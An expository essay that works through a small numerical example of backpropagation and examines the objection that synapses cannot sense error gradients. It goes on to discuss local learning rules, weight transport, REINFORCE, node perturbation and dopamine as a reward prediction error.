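# The Biological-Plausibility Objection to Backpropagation: Can Error Gradients and Loss Functions Be Learning Signals?

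## What backpropagation computes and what a synapse can sense

Backpropagation is the algorithm that trains most artificial neural networks. For each adjustable connection, it calculates how much a small change would raise or lower the network's error. A training program then shifts each connection slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over many examples. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the procedure for layered networks, and it is still the standard method. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) lists transformers (the design behind current chatbots) and diffusion models (which generate images) among the systems that depend on it.

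Brains also learn by changing the connections between neurons. The biological-plausibility objection, which neuroscientists raised soon after 1986, is that they could not do so by anything like backpropagation. A synapse, the junction where one neuron influences another, can respond only to what reaches it, and backpropagation requires quantities that seem never to get there.

### Neurons, weights and the loss

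An artificial neuron holds a single number, its activity, which loosely represents the firing rate of a biological neuron. Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer takes its activities from the data (such as the brightness of each pixel in an image), the output layer gives the network's answer, and any layers in between are called hidden layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the activity passing along it. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and usually applies a nonlinear function, the activation function, to the total. A positive weight is analogous to an excitatory synapse and a negative weight to an inhibitory one. Learning consists of changing the weights.

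Hidden neurons make networks powerful but also make learning hard. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was mirror-symmetric. No single input provides evidence about symmetry, so direct connections from input to output cannot solve the task. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible inputs, the network solved it with two hidden neurons. Each had weights of equal size and opposite sign at mirrored positions, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero. The training data specified the correct output but not what the hidden neurons should do.

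The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each connection contributed to success or failure. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) illustrates it with a child learning to name letters. A wrong name may come from faulty connections in visual areas, speech areas, the associative areas between them, or all of these, but the parent's correction applies only to the sound the child made.

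Training needs a score to improve, and the loss function supplies it: a formula for how bad the output is. Rumelhart and colleagues used half the squared difference between output and target, summed over output neurons and examples. (The half is there only to tidy the derivative.) The error gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and gradient descent moves each weight a small distance against its gradient:

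change in w = −η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is the learning rate, a small constant that sets the size of the step. Strictly, backpropagation only computes the gradients. García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, separate this from the weight update, since several update methods can use the same gradients.

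### Two passes through the network

Backpropagation finds all the gradients in two passes. In the forward pass, which runs from input to output, each layer computes its activities from the layer below, and the computer stores them all. The backward pass runs from output to input and assigns every neuron an error signal, which is the rate at which the loss falls as that neuron's activity rises (minus the error gradient for the activity).

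With the half-squared loss, the error signal of an output neuron is simply target minus output. A hidden neuron has no target, so its error signal has to come from somewhere else. Suppose the activity of hidden neuron i rises slightly. Every neuron k that i feeds then rises too, by the same amount times the weight from i to k, and each of those rises lowers the loss at a rate equal to k's own error signal. Adding these effects together gives the recursion at the heart of the algorithm:

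δᵢ = Σₖ wₖᵢ δₖ

where δᵢ is the error signal of neuron i and wₖᵢ is the weight from i to k. In words, a hidden neuron's error signal is the weighted sum of the error signals above it. The same formula then works for the next layer down, and so on to the bottom of the network. If the neurons have a nonlinear activation function, each term also includes the slope of that function at neuron k.

Once the error signals exist, the rule for each weight is short:

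change in weight = η × (activity of the sending neuron) × (error signal of the receiving neuron)

again with a slope, this time the receiving neuron's, if there is a nonlinear activation function.

Backpropagation is attractive because a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, however many weights the network has. The obvious alternative is to nudge each weight in turn and rerun the network to measure the change in loss. This takes one extra run per weight, which is impractical for a network with a billion weights.

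### One training step, worked in full

The smallest network that shows all of this has one neuron per layer and no activation function. The input is 1. The hidden activity is h = w1 × input and the output is y = w2 × h, with w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 0.8. The target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error.

The forward pass gives:

- h = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- y = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- loss = ½ × (1 − 0.4)² = 0.18

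The backward pass gives:

- error signal at the output = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6
- error signal at the hidden neuron = w2 × 0.6 = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

We can check the 0.48 by changing h slightly. Raising h from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the output to 0.408 and lowers the loss to about 0.1752. The loss falls by about 0.0048 for a rise of 0.01 in h, or 0.48 per unit of h.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change as follows:

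- w1 rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.48 = 0.048, to 0.548
- w2 rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03, to 0.83

The new output is 0.548 × 0.83, or about 0.455, and the loss falls from 0.18 to about 0.149. A second step with the same input takes the output to about 0.51. w1 received the larger change because the loss is more sensitive to it at these values, which is a simple example of credit assignment.

Suppose the hidden neuron also fed a second output neuron, through a weight of −0.5, and that second neuron had an error signal of 0.2. The hidden error signal would then be 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.38. The two outputs contribute with opposite signs, and each error is scaled by its weight. Now suppose instead that the input neuron were itself a hidden neuron with more layers beneath it. Its error signal would be w1 × 0.48 = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation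 for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) explains that the algorithm assigns blame by multiplying errors by all the weights on a neuron's axon (its output fibre) and further downstream. A neuron's error signal therefore depends on more of the network the further the neuron is from the output.

### What a synapse can sense

In a biological synapse, a brief electrical pulse, or spike, in the sending (presynaptic) neuron releases a chemical, the neurotransmitter, into a narrow gap. The chemical binds to receptors on the receiving (postsynaptic) neuron and changes that neuron's voltage. The size of this voltage change is the counterpart of a weight. According to *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018), the size is closely related to the number of receptors of one type and to the volume of the spine, a small bump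 on the receiving neuron. Many excitatory synapses sit on spines.

To say that a synapse can "sense" a quantity means only that the quantity is locally available, that is, physically present at the synapse in time to influence how the synapse changes. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, put the requirement in physical terms: a synapse can change its strength using only the chemical and electrical signals at the synapse itself. The main candidates are these:

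- Presynaptic activity, through the neurotransmitter in the gap. For glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, a common model has the signal jump with each spike and fade over a few milliseconds.
- Postsynaptic activity. When the receiving neuron fires, the spike also travels back into its dendrites, the branches that hold its incoming synapses. Neuroscientists call this a backpropagating action potential, but it carries only the fact that the neuron fired and has nothing to do with the algorithm.
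- The local voltage and the local concentration of calcium, which can change even when the receiving neuron does not fire.
- Diffuse chemicals, or neuromodulators, such as dopamine, serotonin, acetylcholine and norepinephrine, which small groups of neurons release over large parts of the brain. They can carry information about reward, the expectation of reward, or the importance of an event.

A synapse can sense a few further signals from its immediate neighbourhood. *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (2024) describes calcium that spreads from one active synapse to those beside it, and messengers such as nitric oxide that the receiving neuron releases and that diffuse back to nearby presynaptic terminals. The synapse can also sense its own current strength.

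Researchers do not regard the list as complete, because biologists do not know every biochemical signal at a synapse or what those signals could approximate. Bredenberg and Savin call locality "a slippery concept" for this reason. Even a firing rate is a slight idealization, because spikes arrive one at a time and the synapse would need some machinery to average them. In practice, theorists accept a learning rule as local if it uses only reasonably simple functions of the listed signals. The error signal at a hidden neuron has trouble meeting even this loose standard.

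### Hebb's rule and the third factor

The classic local learning rule goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the sending neuron repeatedly helps to make the receiving neuron fire. In its simplest mathematical form:

change in weight = η × (presynaptic activity) × (postsynaptic activity)

Both factors are on the list. Later versions replace the postsynaptic activity with a function of it. In the Bienenstock-Cooper-Munro model, for example, the weight grows when the receiving neuron's firing rate is above a threshold and shrinks when the rate is below it.

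Hebb's rule does not use the target, so it reduces the loss in the small network only by luck. It raises w1 by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and w2 by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, which moves the output from 0.4 to 0.451, almost exactly as far as backpropagation moves it. If the target had been 0 instead of 1, the rule would have made the same changes, and the loss would have risen from 0.08 to about 0.10. Even with a target of 1, the weights would keep growing after the output had passed it.

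Three-factor rules address this by adding a modulating signal:

change in weight = η × (presynaptic activity) × (postsynaptic activity) × M

M might be the reward received minus the reward expected, probably carried by dopamine. If M is zero, nothing changes, and if M is negative, the connection weakens. The signal can also arrive after the activity it acts on. In the versions that Gerstner and colleagues review, joint activity on the two sides of a synapse leaves a temporary chemical flag there, called an eligibility trace, and the weight changes only if the modulator arrives before the trace fades.

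In the standard three-factor rule, M is the same number for every neuron it reaches. Neurons that release dopamine and similar chemicals have axons that branch over large regions of cortex, so one burst reaches many synapses at once. Gerstner and colleagues point out that backpropagation fits the three-factor template only if M becomes a separate number for each neuron, equal to the weighted sum of the errors in the next layer. This sum is the recursion in backpropagation, and they say computing it requires a well-tuned feedback circuit from the output to earlier layers.

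### The update of w1, term by term

The change in w1 was 0.1 × 1 × 0.48, and written out in full it is:

change in w1 = η × input × w2 × (target − output) = 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.6

The learning rate, 0.1, is a constant, and the chemistry of the synapse could fix it. The input, 1, is the presynaptic activity, which is on the list, though it has to leave some trace that lasts until the error signal arrives. The hidden activity, 0.5, does not appear at all. Hebb's rule has the activity of the receiving neuron in the place where backpropagation has its error signal. (A nonlinear activation function would bring in the slope at the hidden neuron, and that depends on the neuron's own state, so a synapse could plausibly estimate it.)

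The remaining number, 0.48, is not on the list. It is the product of two numbers from elsewhere in the network. The 0.8 is w2, the strength of a different synapse, at the far end of the hidden neuron's axon and on the dendrites of another cell. The 0.6 is the error at the output. Daniel Yamins, a computational neuroscientist at Stanford, made the same distinction in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*, saying that a neuron can have access to its own synaptic weights but not to another neuron's.

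The update to w2 was 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, where 0.5 is the synapse's presynaptic activity and 0.6 is the gap between the output neuron's activity and the target. If some other input delivered the target to the output neuron, all three factors could be present at that cell, so the difficulty is mainly in the hidden layers.

No local rule can recover the 0.48 from the signals available at w1's synapse, as the table below shows. In every row, the input is 1, w1 is 0.5 and the hidden activity is 0.5, so the conditions on both sides of the synapse are identical.

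| w2 | Target | Output | Error signal at output | Error signal at hidden neuron | Change backpropagation makes to w1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | +0.048 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.32 | −0.032 |
| −0.8 | 1 | −0.4 | 1.4 | −1.12 | −0.112 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any rule that depends only on the two activities and w1 makes the same change in all four rows, so it cannot match backpropagation in more than one of them. Broadcasting the output error as a third factor helps with the second row, where the error turns negative and w1 should fall, but not with the third. In the third row, the output error is positive, as in the first, but w1 should fall because the hidden neuron now inhibits the output.

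A better choice of broadcast number could not fix this in a larger network. Suppose two hidden neurons, each with input 1 and activity 0.5, feed the same output through weights of 0.8 and −0.8. The output is 0, its error signal is 1, and the hidden neurons' error signals are 0.8 and −0.8. Their incoming synapses have identical local conditions and receive the same broadcast, so on that example a three-factor rule changes both by the same amount, while backpropagation changes them in opposite directions.

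Each step of the recursion still uses only numbers from the layer directly above, and Rumelhart and colleagues noted that parallel hardware could easily carry out the weight changes with local computations. A hardware designer can add wires that run backward, but in a brain, something would have to carry the 0.6 back to the hidden neuron and multiply it by 0.8 on arrival. This requires a second copy of w2 on the return path, a requirement researchers call weight transport.

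## The objection as an argument

To change w1 in the small network, backpropagation used the number 0.48, which no signal at w1's synapse carries. The objection extends that case to brains:

1. A synapse can change only in response to locally available quantities.
2. Backpropagation's update uses quantities that are not locally available.
3. So brains do not run backpropagation as written.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since denying it means holding that a synapse responds to something that never reaches it. Premise 2 is a claim about anatomy and chemistry, and the equations don't show whether some nerve fibre brings the 0.48 to the hidden neuron. The objection is therefore only as strong as the evidence that brains lack a way to deliver this signal.

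The words "as written" also matter, because a brain could do something very similar to backpropagation without running it exactly. Exact backpropagation multiplies the output error, 0.6, by the current value of w2, 0.8, which gives the hidden neuron an error signal of 0.48. A brain that used 0.7 instead of 0.8 would produce a signal of 0.42, which has the right sign and roughly the right size.

### The early texts

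Stephen Grossberg, a neural-network theorist at Boston University, had been developing a rival account of learning, Adaptive Resonance Theory, since 1976. His paper *Competitive Learning* (Grossberg, 1987) compared it with backpropagation and two other models of cognition, and researchers usually credit this paper with the weight transport objection. In *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (Grossberg, 2020), he restated the objection, arguing that backpropagation computes the error in one place and adjusts weights in another, with no pathway in the network that naturally carries the error between them. Grossberg uses "weight transport" both for moving the error and for copying the weights, but these are separate problems, because a feedback fibre could carry the error without providing a copy of w2.

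Francis Crick, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA and later turned to neuroscience, brought the complaint to a wide readership in *Nature*. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) granted that the new algorithms seemed to promise a fresh approach to the brain, but judged most of the networks "unrealistic in important respects". He knew the field, having co-written a chapter for the 1986 collection in which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams set out backpropagation at length.

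In *Is backpropagation biologically plausible?* (1989), David Stork asked what a brain would need in order to run the algorithm. He used a strict definition of locality, under which a component can influence only the components it physically touches. He also required each design to stay stable and to degrade gradually when parts failed. Several designs met the physical constraints, but they needed finely structured wiring, and more neurons and synapses than the usual diagrams of backpropagation suggest. All of them used gating synapses, at which one input multiplies the effect of another, and none used Hebbian synapses. Stork concluded that neurobiology could implement backpropagation in principle, but that experiments had yet to support wiring of this kind. On this account, premise 2 is an empirical claim that looks likely but could be false.

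Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, agreed with the critics. In *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (1989), he called backpropagation implausible as a biological model because there was no evidence that synapses can work in reverse, or that neurons can send error derivatives backward through a linear function while sending activities forward through a nonlinear one. He proposed treating the algorithm as a demonstration of what gradient descent can learn, without implying that the brain does gradient descent "in the same way", which leaves open the possibility that the brain does it differently.

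### Three meanings of "unmeasurable"

Critics sometimes state the objection by calling gradients or losses unmeasurable. For the argument above, "unmeasurable" need only mean that a synapse cannot sense the quantity. This meaning is easy to confuse with two others.

The whole organism may be unable to measure a quantity that a learning rule requires. Bredenberg and Savin point out that gradient descent assumes some part of the brain knows the desired output, which is impossible for many real tasks. Hinton describes an intermediate case, in which someone imitating a sound can hear both the target and their own attempt, but nobody tells them how their tongue and lips should have moved. Rumelhart suggested training a second network to predict the sound from the movements, then sending the error back through that network. So an organism may have an error for the sound it made but not for the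 movements that produced it. This problem is separate from locality. A child who hears the correct name of a letter has a target, even though no synapse in the child's visual cortex does. If there is no target at all, the organism cannot compute even the update to w2.

An experimenter may also be unable to measure a quantity. Suppose a neuroscientist watches w1 rise by 0.048. Half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.1 predicts this change, but so does the full squared error with a learning rate of 0.05, because the hidden error signal doubles to 0.96. Bredenberg and Savin prove more generally that a learning rule that lowers one loss also lowers any smooth, increasing function of it, and that all these losses have the same best weights. Recordings can therefore narrow down what a brain might be minimizing but cannot identify a single formula.

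None of this supports premise 2. An experimenter can often measure something that a synapse cannot detect. For example, a researcher who nudged the hidden neuron and scored the output would find the 0.48 directly. Conversely, a synapse might respond to a chemical that no one has yet learned to record.

### What counts as local

The hardest case for premise 1 is an error that one part of the brain computes and an axon carries to another. Suppose a separate circuit computes the 0.48 and an axon carries it to the hidden neuron. The number is then local by the definition used here, and also by Stork's, because the axon is in physical contact with the cell.

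Baldi and Sadowski (2015), in *A Theory of Local Learning*, make this explicit. They argue that a theorist should first state which variables count as local and then state the formula that combines them. If the backpropagated error is not on the list of local variables, backpropagation is not a local rule. If it is on the list, the rule is local and even looks Hebbian, as a simple product of one presynaptic and one postsynaptic term. (They add that the error might not be the same kind of quantity as a firing rate, which could still disqualify it as Hebbian.)

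Even signals usually accepted as local come from outside the synapse. The receiving neuron's spike has to travel back to the synapse, and dopamine reaches the cortex from cells deep in the brain. A signal therefore counts as local if it reaches the synapse in time, wherever it originates.

If theorists may propose any wiring they like, though, they can make every rule local. Bredenberg and Savin note that made-up wiring is a way to "cheat" at locality, so they require that a model not depend on circuit features that researchers have shown not to exist. This is a lenient test, since a theorist may still propose wiring that nobody has looked for. It also points to a weakness in premise 2. Bredenberg and Savin report that there is no evidence of a system for copying weights in the brain, which is weaker than evidence that there is none.

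Locality also differs from supervision, as Baldi and Sadowski stress. A rule that uses a target is local if the target reaches the synapse, and a rule without a target is nonlocal if it depends on activity or weights far away in the network.

Baldi and Sadowski work out a further consequence of premise 1 for networks in which every hidden synapse uses only its own weight and the activities of the two neurons it connects, whatever formula combines them. Such a network can learn interesting features of its inputs, but it cannot learn complex input-output functions, even when the top layer has targets. The mirror-symmetry task from 1986 shows why. If all 64 patterns are equally common, the six inputs are statistically independent, so they give no reason to pair position 1 with position 6 rather than position 2. Only the targets contain that information, and a rule that never receives it can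 find the pairing only by luck. To learn such tasks, the network needs a way to carry information about the targets back to the deep layers, which Baldi and Sadowski call a learning channel. To illustrate the distances involved, they calculate that if a synapse were the size of a fist, the violin bow it helps to control would be 1,000 miles away.

So if brains learn functions of this kind, they must send something backward. The dispute over premise 2 is about what they send.

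### What backpropagation demands

Critics have objected to five features of backpropagation in particular. The table lists each feature with the main reason to think the objection to it is not decisive.

| Demand | Where it arises | Why critics doubt it | What softens the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching backward weights | The 0.6 must be multiplied by w2's own value, 0.8, on the way back | No known mechanism copies the strength of one synapse to another on a different cell | Some related models still work when the match is only approximate |
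| Signed errors | The hidden error signal is 0.48 when the target is 1 and −0.32 when it is 0 | A firing rate cannot be negative | A neuron could signal a negative error by firing below its usual rate |
| Separate phases | Errors flow back only after the forward pass, and must not disturb the activities | Animals often learn while they act | Some learning happens in pauses or in sleep |
| Stored activities | The input of 1 must still be on record when the 0.48 arrives | The transmitter signal fades within milliseconds | An eligibility trace can hold a record of recent activity |
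| Derivatives of spikes | With a nonlinear activation function, each update includes its slope | A spike is all or nothing, so it has no useful slope | The probability of a spike can change smoothly |

Premise 2 is true if even one quantity is nonlocal, so the critics need only one of these five demands to hold up, whereas anyone who claims that brains run backpropagation exactly has to meet all five.

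Matching the backward weights is the most serious problem. The easiest way to supply a copy of w2 would be a return connection of the same strength from the output neuron to the hidden neuron. Bredenberg and Savin show that this clashes with Dale's law, the rule that a neuron's transmitters are either excitatory or inhibitory but not both. If an excitatory neuron connects to an inhibitory one, the forward weight is positive and the return weight must be negative, so the two can never match. This rules out direct copying between such pairs but not every indirect scheme, which is where several later proposals start.

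The strength of the objection to separate phases depends on the kind of learning. According to Bredenberg and Savin, experimenters have observed learning-related changes during behaviour, in short rests between trials, and over long periods of sleep. A learning rule with a distinct offline phase would be a poor model of the changes during behaviour but a reasonable candidate for those during sleep.

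Storing activities becomes a much larger problem when the network has loops, so that its state at one moment feeds into the next. Hinton notes that backpropagation then has to run backward through time, which requires storing the history of every neuron's states. An eligibility trace holds far less information than that history.

The problem with spikes concerns the model of the neuron more than the learning rule. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) grade the two separately in their survey of neural models, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, because a network can have realistic neurons but an unrealistic way of learning. Their example is a network of spiking neurons trained with surrogate gradients, a method that replaces the jump of a spike with a smooth curve in the backward pass. The network communicates roughly as neurons do, but its training still depends on gradients from a global loss.

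### Two stronger conclusions

People often conclude more from the argument than that brains do not run backpropagation as written. One stronger conclusion is that brains follow no gradient at all. Feng and Du (2026) come close to this in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*. They say that the brain has no central teacher to supply error signals, that its local rules have no global objective, and that chemicals such as dopamine instead solve credit assignment "without explicit error gradients".

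To get from the original argument to this conclusion, one must add a premise: that no process using only local quantities moves the weights in a direction that tracks the gradient. This is much harder to defend, because a learning rule can track a gradient without computing one. For small changes, the mathematical condition for lowering the loss, which Bredenberg and Savin derive, is

Σ (change in weight) × (rate at which the loss falls as that weight rises) > 0

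where the sum runs over all the weights. In the small network, with a target of 1, the loss falls at a rate of 0.48 as w1 rises and 0.30 as w2 rises. Hebb's rule changes the weights by 0.05 and 0.02, which gives a sum of 0.024 + 0.006 = 0.03, and the loss does fall by about 0.03. With a target of 0, the two rates are −0.32 and −0.20. The same changes then give −0.02, and the loss rises by about that much. So if an animal's learning steadily lowers some smooth loss in small steps, its synaptic changes must follow the gradient of that loss at least loosely. One could still reply that the brain has no loss to lower, but this is a separate claim, and premises 1 and 2 give it no support.

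Local rules can also match backpropagation more closely. Ronald Williams, a co-author of the 1986 paper, published the REINFORCE algorithm in 1992. It uses random fluctuations in activity and a single broadcast reward. Suppose the hidden activity in the small network jitters between 0.51 and 0.49, and every synapse receives a chemical signal equal to the usual loss, 0.18, minus the current loss. The signal is 0.004768 when the activity is 0.51 and −0.004832 when it is 0.49. The synapse multiplies each signal by the jitter that produced it, +0.01 or −0.01, and divides by the jitter squared, which gives 0.4768 and 0.4832. The average is 0.48, the error signal that backpropagation computes, although the synapse received neither w2 nor the output error.

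This also distinguishes the two hidden neurons with outgoing weights of 0.8 and −0.8, which could not be told apart by any rule that used only their average activities and a broadcast. If they jitter independently, the broadcast tends to rise with the jitter of one and fall with the jitter of the other.

REINFORCE is noisy because thousands of neurons vary randomly at once, so most of any change in reward comes from neurons other than the one being adjusted. Bredenberg and Savin report that performance falls rapidly as the number of neurons or the delay before reward grows, so REINFORCE alone is unlikely to explain how large brains learn. But it shows that learning without an explicit gradient can still involve a gradient. Feng and Du's suggestion, a broadcast reward combined with small local perturbations of synapses, is closely related to REINFORCE.

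Baldi and Sadowski treat the question as a matter of degree. They define the capacity of a learning channel as the number of bits of information about the gradient it provides per weight, divided by the number of operations per weight. Backpropagation scores highest among the algorithms they compare, but the others also score above zero.

The other strong conclusion, that machines should not use backpropagation, depends on an unstated premise that a limit on synapses is also a limit, or at least a good guide, for machines. Physically it is not a limit, since an ordinary computer can fetch w2 from memory whenever it needs it. The argument therefore has to rest on some practical advantage of working as brains do, and Grossberg tries to supply one. A 1988 article listed 17 differences between backpropagation and Adaptive Resonance Theory, nearly all of them about performance, such as learning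 continuously rather than offline. The 2020 paper mainly emphasizes catastrophic forgetting, in which new training suddenly wipes out part of what a network had learned. It also quotes Hinton's 2017 remark about backpropagation, "throw it all away and start over".

Catastrophic forgetting is a separate problem from locality. Grossberg attributes it to all inputs passing through the same weights and each update responding only to the current data. A brain-like circuit that delivered perfect error signals to every synapse would forget in the same way. As of August 2026, Al Mubasher and Awad found that the largest systems still relied on backpropagation or closely related methods.

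### Is "biologically plausible" a usable standard?

In ordinary use, a learning rule is biologically plausible if nothing it requires conflicts with what biologists know about brains. This is broader than locality, and vaguer. Bredenberg and Savin break it into seven requirements. A good model should:

- improve performance on a stated objective
- use only local information
- need no wiring that the brain is known to lack
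- assign credit across time as well as across the network
- learn during behaviour, where animals do
- keep working as networks and tasks grow
- make predictions that experimenters can test

Bredenberg and Savin score well-known algorithms against the first six requirements. Backpropagation fails on locality and on learning during behaviour, and passes the rest. REINFORCE fails only on scaling to larger problems. These scores are generous, because an algorithm passes a requirement if any study has shown a version of it passing. An algorithm can therefore pass every requirement even if no single model has met them all, something they describe as extremely difficult to do.

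In *Levels of biological plausibility*, Love (2020) wants to drop the term "biological plausibility". Love, a cognitive scientist, argues that researchers apply it according to taste. They called early neural networks plausible, although most of these were never linked to brain data, and called ACT-R, a rule-based model of thinking, implausible, although others have used it to interpret brain scans. One of Love's examples compares two models of human object recognition. One is trained with backpropagation and best matches recordings from the visual cortex. The other matches them less well but uses a learning rule inspired by apical dendrites, the long upper branches of cortical neurons. Love thinks that calling the second model more plausible only shows which data one cares about, and that researchers should instead name the data and choose the model that best predicts them without being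 needlessly flexible.

I would not be surprised if many uses of the phrase deserve this criticism.

Love concedes, however, that a claim of plausibility has substance if it rests on a stated finding or a known constraint. The argument against backpropagation can meet that condition because it concerns a specific quantity, the strength of a synapse on another cell, which the algorithm needs at a specific place. Finding a mechanism that delivers the quantity there would refute the argument.

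A loose standard can still exclude some learning rules. Every version of the standard excludes a rule in which w1's synapse uses the value of w2 with no physical route between them, and every version allows a rule that needs only presynaptic activity, postsynaptic activity and a fading trace. Researchers disagree about whether a brain could grow a second set of connections that comes to match the forward ones, and about how close the match would have to be.

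Love's example also shows a limit of choosing models by their fit to data. Recordings from an adult visual cortex are evidence about what it has learned, but different learning rules can produce similar end states. A network trained with backpropagation may match the recordings best even if the cortex learned by a different rule. To compare learning rules, experimenters need data from the learning process, such as which signals reach a neuron while its synapses are changing.

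## The loss function as a signal

Researchers use the word "loss" for a score from the outside world, an error that a brain computes, and a formula that a theorist uses to describe learning. In the small network, when the output is 0.4 and the target is 1, the score is 0.18, the error is 0.6, and the formula is ½ × (target − output)².

A synapse could sense the score, because an animal gets more or less food according to how well it did, and a diffuse chemical could carry that single number to every cell. But the score doesn't indicate which way the weights should change. An output of 1.6 would also give a loss of 0.18, and both weights would then have to shrink instead of growing. So when the loss is a score, it is easy to deliver, and the locality problem lies entirely in its gradient.

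The error of 0.6 does have a direction, and it exists in the brain as the activity of whichever cells compare the outcome with the target. The familiar obstacles to using it as a learning signal are delivering it to the synapses and weight transport.

A loss function can describe learning in the brain even if no part of the brain can evaluate it. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl lowers its potential energy without sensing it, and a physicist can still use the formula for energy to predict where the ball will stop. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) points out that many processes look like optimization, including the laws of physics and evolution. A theorist who proposes a loss function still has to show that it predicts how synapses change, which is hard.

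### Estimating a gradient from a single score

A learner that receives only a score can still find the gradient by trial and error. In the small network, REINFORCE recovered the hidden neuron's error signal of 0.48 from jitter and a broadcast score. In node perturbation, a closely related method, every neuron gets a small random nudge at the same moment, and the learner receives one score for the combined effect. *Tutorial 1*, by Richards, Pogodin and colleagues, part of a course from the online school Neuromatch Academy, gives the derivation in a few lines.

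Call the nudge to neuron i ξᵢ, and suppose that the nudges are independent of one another, with mean zero and variance σ². If they are small, their effects on the loss add up:

fall in loss ≈ Σₖ δₖ ξₖ

where δₖ is the error signal of neuron k. Each neuron then multiplies the fall in loss by its own nudge and divides by σ²:

estimate for neuron i = ξᵢ × (fall in loss) / σ² = δᵢ ξᵢ² / σ² + (terms in δₖ ξₖ ξᵢ / σ² for every other neuron k)

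On average, ξᵢ² equals σ², so the first term averages to δᵢ. Each of the other terms contains a product of two independent nudges, so they average to zero. The average estimate is therefore the error signal that backpropagation would compute. Multiplying it by the learning rate and the presynaptic activity gives the weight change.

Like REINFORCE, this rule uses only locally available quantities: the presynaptic activity, the neuron's deviation from its usual activity, and a broadcast signal of how much better or worse the outcome was than usual.

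The words "than usual" are important. If the learner broadcast the raw loss instead of the fall in loss, each estimate in the small network with σ = 0.01 would contain an extra random term with a standard deviation of 0.18 / 0.01 = 18, when the true value is 0.48. The extra term averages zero, so the rule would still be right on average, but it would take very many trials to average out the noise. Subtracting the expected loss removes the term.

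### What a thousand neurons cost

Even with the subtraction, each neuron's estimate contains noise from every other neuron's nudge. If the nudges follow a Gaussian distribution, Richards and colleagues show that

variance of the estimate for neuron i = δᵢ² + Σₖ δₖ²

where the sum runs over all N neurons, including i. For the single hidden neuron of the small network, the variance is 2 × 0.48² = 0.46 and the standard deviation is 0.68, already larger than the value of 0.48.

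If there are 1,000 hidden neurons, each with an error signal of either 0.48 or −0.48, the variance of one neuron's estimate is 0.23 + 1,000 × 0.23, or about 231, and the standard deviation is about 15.2. A single trial gives a neuron the right sign only about 51% of the time. Averaging over n trials divides the variance by n, so it takes about 1,000 trials to reduce the standard deviation to 0.48 and about 100,000 to reduce it to a tenth of that. At one trial per second, 100,000 trials take 28 hours for a single input with the weights held fixed.

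The quality of a neuron's estimate depends on how many neurons affect the loss. If only one of the 1,000 did, its estimate would be as good as in the small network, because the others would add no noise.

Nudging weights is noisier than nudging neurons. If each of the 1,000 neurons has 1,000 inputs, there are a million weights and a million sources of noise. *Tutorial 1* shows that in a single layer, the variance grows with the number of outputs under node perturbation, but with the number of outputs times the number of inputs under weight perturbation. *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026) finds a similar gap in networks with a fixed random core and a trainable output layer, where the added variance is proportional to the size of the core under node perturbation and to its square under weight perturbation. According to *An Educated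 Guess* (2026), the number of trials that weight perturbation needs for a given accuracy must grow with the number of parameters. *Noise-based reward-modulated learning* (2025) adds noise to the neurons to avoid this extra variance.

A single noisy update rarely raises the loss on the example that produced it. If the nudges lowered the loss, every neuron shifts in the direction of its nudge, and if they raised it, every neuron shifts the other way. For small steps, both shifts lower the loss. The changes to all 1,000 neurons form a vector with 1,000 dimensions. A vector in the same direction as backpropagation's lowers the loss fastest, and one at 90 degrees to it leaves the loss unchanged. The vector from one trial of node perturbation typically lies at 88 or 89 degrees, and it is often 20 or 30 times too long. Most of it does nothing for the current example but can spoil the network's answers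 to other inputs, so the learning rate has to be tiny.

Engineers do use related gradient-free methods, even on large models, and sometimes there is no alternative. As Marblestone and colleagues note, an agent that gets its rewards from an unknown environment cannot compute the gradient of those rewards, so it has to explore at some level. But it could explore by varying only a few outputs, such as the choice of a movement, and use a better method for the many neurons that produce them.

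### Dopamine as the broadcast

Dopamine firing is a good candidate for the broadcast number. In monkey recordings that Schultz, Dayan and Montague described in 1997, dopamine neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the neurons fired in a burst at the cue and responded little to the juice itself. If the juice then failed to arrive, firing dipped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due. The signal behaves like the reward received minus the reward expected, which is called a reward prediction error. The reward comes from the world, and the brain computes the expectation. The difference between them is the signed, baseline-corrected score that node perturbation requires.

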